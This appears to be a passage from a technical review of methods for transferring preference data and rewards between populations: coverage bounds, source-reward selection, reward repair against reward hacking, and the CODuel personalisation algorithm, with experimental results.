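coverage coefficient ≤ 1 + κ · (shortfall of π) / β.

The shortfall is β·KL(π ‖ π_T), as derived earlier. A small KL divergence alone wouldn't be enough, because it averages over π's responses and so gives little weight to those π rarely produces. The limit on log-probabilities ensures that each of these responses has at least e^(−2R/β) times the probability under π that it has under π_T. κ comes from this bound and grows roughly as e^(2R/β).

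The next table gives the bound for a policy whose shortfall is only 0.01β.

| R/β | Bound on the coverage coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 221 |
| 10 | 4.9 million |

The last row corresponds to rewards that span one point at β = 0.1. In the learning guarantee the paper relies on, the number of votes needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so even a coefficient of 221 would require about 49,000 times as many votes as perfect coverage. The lemma is informative only when regularisation is strong relative to the range of rewards.

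Without regularisation, a policy's high value does not guarantee coverage. Suppose one answer has a reward of R and all the others have R − 2ε. At β = 0, the best policy always writes the first answer. A policy that always writes one of the others has a value only 2ε lower, which can be arbitrarily small, but votes on its responses provide no information about the best answer because it never writes it. With a KL penalty, neither policy would be close to optimal, because both always write the same answer while the reference policy varies its answers.

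### Selecting among sources of unknown quality

Huang and colleagues' algorithm starts with a policy optimised for each source reward. It uses a fraction α of the target votes for an ordinary online learning method. For the rest, it repeatedly fits a reward to all the target votes so far and uses that reward to estimate the value of each source policy. Each estimate gets a bonus that shrinks as votes on that policy's responses accumulate, so the algorithm tries every source before ruling any out.

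Another candidate is a policy trained on the target votes collected so far. The algorithm estimates its value cautiously and collects the next vote with whichever candidate has the highest estimate. Source policies never improve, so this candidate eventually overtakes any source that isn't perfect.

The regret bound limits the total shortfall over t votes. W is the number of sources, and Δ is the best source's shortfall. With a suitable α, and ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on R, the bound is about W·√t while t is below W²/Δ². After enough further votes, it is about √t, regardless of how many policies the method chooses between. With four sources and Δ = 0.1, the first stage would last about 1,600 votes, roughly the size of MedArena.

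However, the omitted factors are very large. The bonus includes a factor of 16·e^(2R)/√N, where N is the number of votes on a source policy's responses. Even at R = 1, this factor exceeds one point, the whole range of rewards, until a source has about 14,000 votes. The constants that depend on R/β are worse. The paper's main corollary sets α to e^(−R/β), which at R/β = 10 leaves one vote in 22,000 for ordinary online learning. The bound takes its final form only once the collected responses cover π_T well. By the paper's argument, this takes on the order of e^(4R/β) votes, which is about 3,000 at R/β = 2 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at R/β = 10. The theorem explains why the approach can work, but it is not a usable guide to how many votes the approach needs.

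For real models, Huang and colleagues replace the value estimates with win rates. The simpler algorithm picks the source whose responses most often beat those of the policy being trained, and uses no source if none wins often enough. A low win rate can show that a source covers π_T badly, but a high one doesn't prove good coverage because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, a policy can win often by moving too far from the reference policy.

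### The summarisation experiments

Huang and colleagues trained an 80-million-parameter model to summarise news articles, using a reward model built on Llama 3 8B in place of the human voters. Two of the four source rewards, ROUGE and BERTScore, measured similarity to a human-written summary. ROUGE counts shared words, and BERTScore compares meanings. The other two were the probabilities that models with 250 million and 770 million parameters gave to a summary. ROUGE was the worst source and the 770-million-parameter model was the best.

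Training had three rounds of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote 32 candidate summaries. Four were chosen using the selected source reward, and four more were added without selection. The simulated voter identified the best and worst of these eight for preference training. The table shows how often the final policy beat each of three alternatives under each of three training losses, with 95% margins over three runs.

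| Training loss | Against no source | Against ROUGE only | Against the best source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.0% ± 1.2 | 53.3% ± 1.5 | 50.6% ± 0.3 |
| IPO | 55.3% ± 1.1 | 51.8% ± 0.5 | 50.3% ± 0.5 |
| XPO | 52.2% ± 1.6 | 53.8% ± 2.9 | 49.2% ± 1.1 |

(DPO is direct preference optimisation, and the other two are variants of it.) Using sources helped, and the algorithm did about as well as a developer who knew from the start which source was best. By the third round it had mostly stopped using the sources, because the policy had become about as good as they were.

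The experiment is a weak test of protection from negative transfer, because the worst source, ROUGE, did little harm even when used alone. With DPO, the final policy beat the ROUGE-only policy about as often as it beat the policy trained without sources, so the ROUGE-only and no-source policies were probably similar in quality. With IPO, the ROUGE-only policy was apparently better than the no-source policy. The lack of harm fits the design, in which the simulated voter labels all the data and a poor source only makes the choice of responses less useful.

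The target sample was also large. Finding the best and worst of eight summaries takes at least ten pairwise comparisons, even with a perfectly consistent judge, so 30,000 prompts would need about 300,000 human votes.

### Repairing a wrong reward

A developer can also keep the source reward and learn a correction to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this by adding a learned term g to a hand-written reward. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, refits g to all the preferences so far, and repeats. Training on the flawed reward produces the behaviour that the reward overrates, so the preferences cover the behaviour where the reward most needs correcting.

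The correction minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus two penalties:

- λ₁ times the average of g², summed over both behaviours in a pair, for pairs that the original reward ranks correctly
- λ₂ times the average of g² for the preferred behaviour only, for pairs that the original reward ranks wrongly.

The λ₁ penalty keeps the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the votes. When the reward ranks a pair wrongly, it may be underrating the winner or overrating the loser. The λ₂ penalty favours lowering the loser's reward, because most known cases of reward hacking involve overrated behaviour. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so they don't permanently prevent other corrections.

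The earlier four-response example shows a strength and a weakness of this objective. The public overrates D by four points and so ranks it above A, but clinicians prefer A. A vote for A over D therefore correctly lowers D's reward. But clinicians and the public both prefer D to C, so votes on that pair push D's correction back towards zero, even though D's reward is still far too high. In this example, the correction would be complete only after the penalties had faded.

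Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the four simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues used, with a harder layout for the tomato grid. They used the true reward to generate noisy preferences between complete runs. After two updates, the repaired reward produced better policies than every alternative in three environments, and in the fourth, traffic, it matched learning a reward from scratch. By the end, its policies matched or beat those from every alternative and were better than the reference policy in all four environments. The repaired reward still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. Replacing the new loss with the ordinary one made results worse and less stable.

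The repair isn't always permanent. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

The paper also proves that, once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. For a developer with no other target data, that would rule out negative transfer. But the proof assumes noiseless preferences, a vote on every pair of behaviours, and people who judge each behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible one. The experiments don't meet these conditions. The theorem also doesn't compare the result with training on the target votes alone. Nobody has yet shown that the method works when the source reward is learned from one group of people and corrected by another.

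### Learning from earlier users

The smallest target sample is one person's first few choices. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas study a tutoring chatbot whose users arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For each question, the chatbot shows answers in two of six teaching styles, and the user picks one. Earlier users' choices are the source, and the current user's choices are the target.

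CODuel runs two learners side by side. For each user, one starts from a description of how earlier users' preferences varied, while the other learns from the current user alone. Both predict every choice before the user makes it. A gate lets the first learner choose the answers only if it has predicted earlier users' choices better than the second. The gate requires at least eight completed users and an average advantage of more than half a standard error.

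Puech and colleagues scored the displayed answers by how close they came to the two best available, with 0 for random pairs and 100 for always showing the best two. On three groups of 350 new students simulated by a language model, CODuel scored 48, 44 and 46, compared with 30, 27 and 28 for the same learner without transfer.

The most useful experiment is a negative control with 300 simulated users who had no preferences in common, so data from earlier users contained no information about later ones. The table gives the total shortfall of the displayed answers.

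| Method | Total shortfall | Change from no transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 865 | |
| CODuel | 867 | Within noise |
| CODuel without the gate | 974 | 13% worse |
| Grouping similar users | 1,283 | 48% worse |
| Learning an average user (Meta-TS) | 1,671 | 93% worse |
| One model for everyone | 1,836 | 112% worse |

When users chose more consistently, the shortfall without transfer fell to 598, while the shortfall with one model for everyone stayed at 1,837, now 207% larger than without transfer. More consistent target votes helped only the method that relied on them, so the harm from pooling grew.

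In a second control, Puech and colleagues shuffled the teaching-style labels in the tutoring data separately for each user. CODuel again stayed within 1% of no transfer. The version without the gate did too, so this control provides little evidence about the gate.

Negative transfer also occurred among users who had something in common. On a group of students with eight distinct profiles, two methods that learn an average user scored 23, below the 30 for no transfer. Tuning their main parameters did not fix this, even when the tuning used the test data. CODuel avoids the problem mainly by learning how users differ. When it was run as if all earlier users were alike, its shortfall on this group rose by 30%.

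The gate slightly disadvantages early users, who get no benefit from transfer while it is closed. On one of the three student groups, removing the gate reduced the total shortfall by 1.5%. More seriously, the gate tests only past users. If a clinician arrived after 300 members of the public, the gate would probably be open, and the system would start from the public's preferences. CODuel always reserves some weight for users unlike any before, but after 300 users the guaranteed minimum is only 6%. Puech and colleagues give no guarantee against harmful transfer, and the method has not yet had real users.

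### What each method needs and what protects it

| Method | What the target has to supply | Protection from negative transfer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained choice of predictor | One set of votes | The result must do nearly as well as a target-only fit on the target votes | The tolerance is wide in small samples |
| Mixed-sample SGD | One set of examples (50 to 100 in the experiments) | A target-only model trains in parallel | The guarantee allows 26 times the target-only rate |
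| Selecting source rewards | New votes throughout training | Every vote comes from the target | Trying poor sources uses up votes |
| Reward repair | New votes in each round | Comparison with the reference policy | The result may be worse than target-only training |
| CODuel | A few choices from each user | A gate compares transfer with no transfer | The next user may differ from all earlier ones |

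Two-stage adapter training and representation anchoring include no check of this kind, so a developer using either would have to add a target-only comparison.

Only the first two methods can work with a fixed set of votes, such as the 1,571 preferences from MedArena. The next two need clinicians to judge responses generated by the developer's own policies, which costs more but collects votes on the responses that matter. When populations truly disagree, collecting every label from the target is the most reliable protection in the table, because it doesn't depend on first detecting the disagreement, which will often fail with only a few hundred votes.
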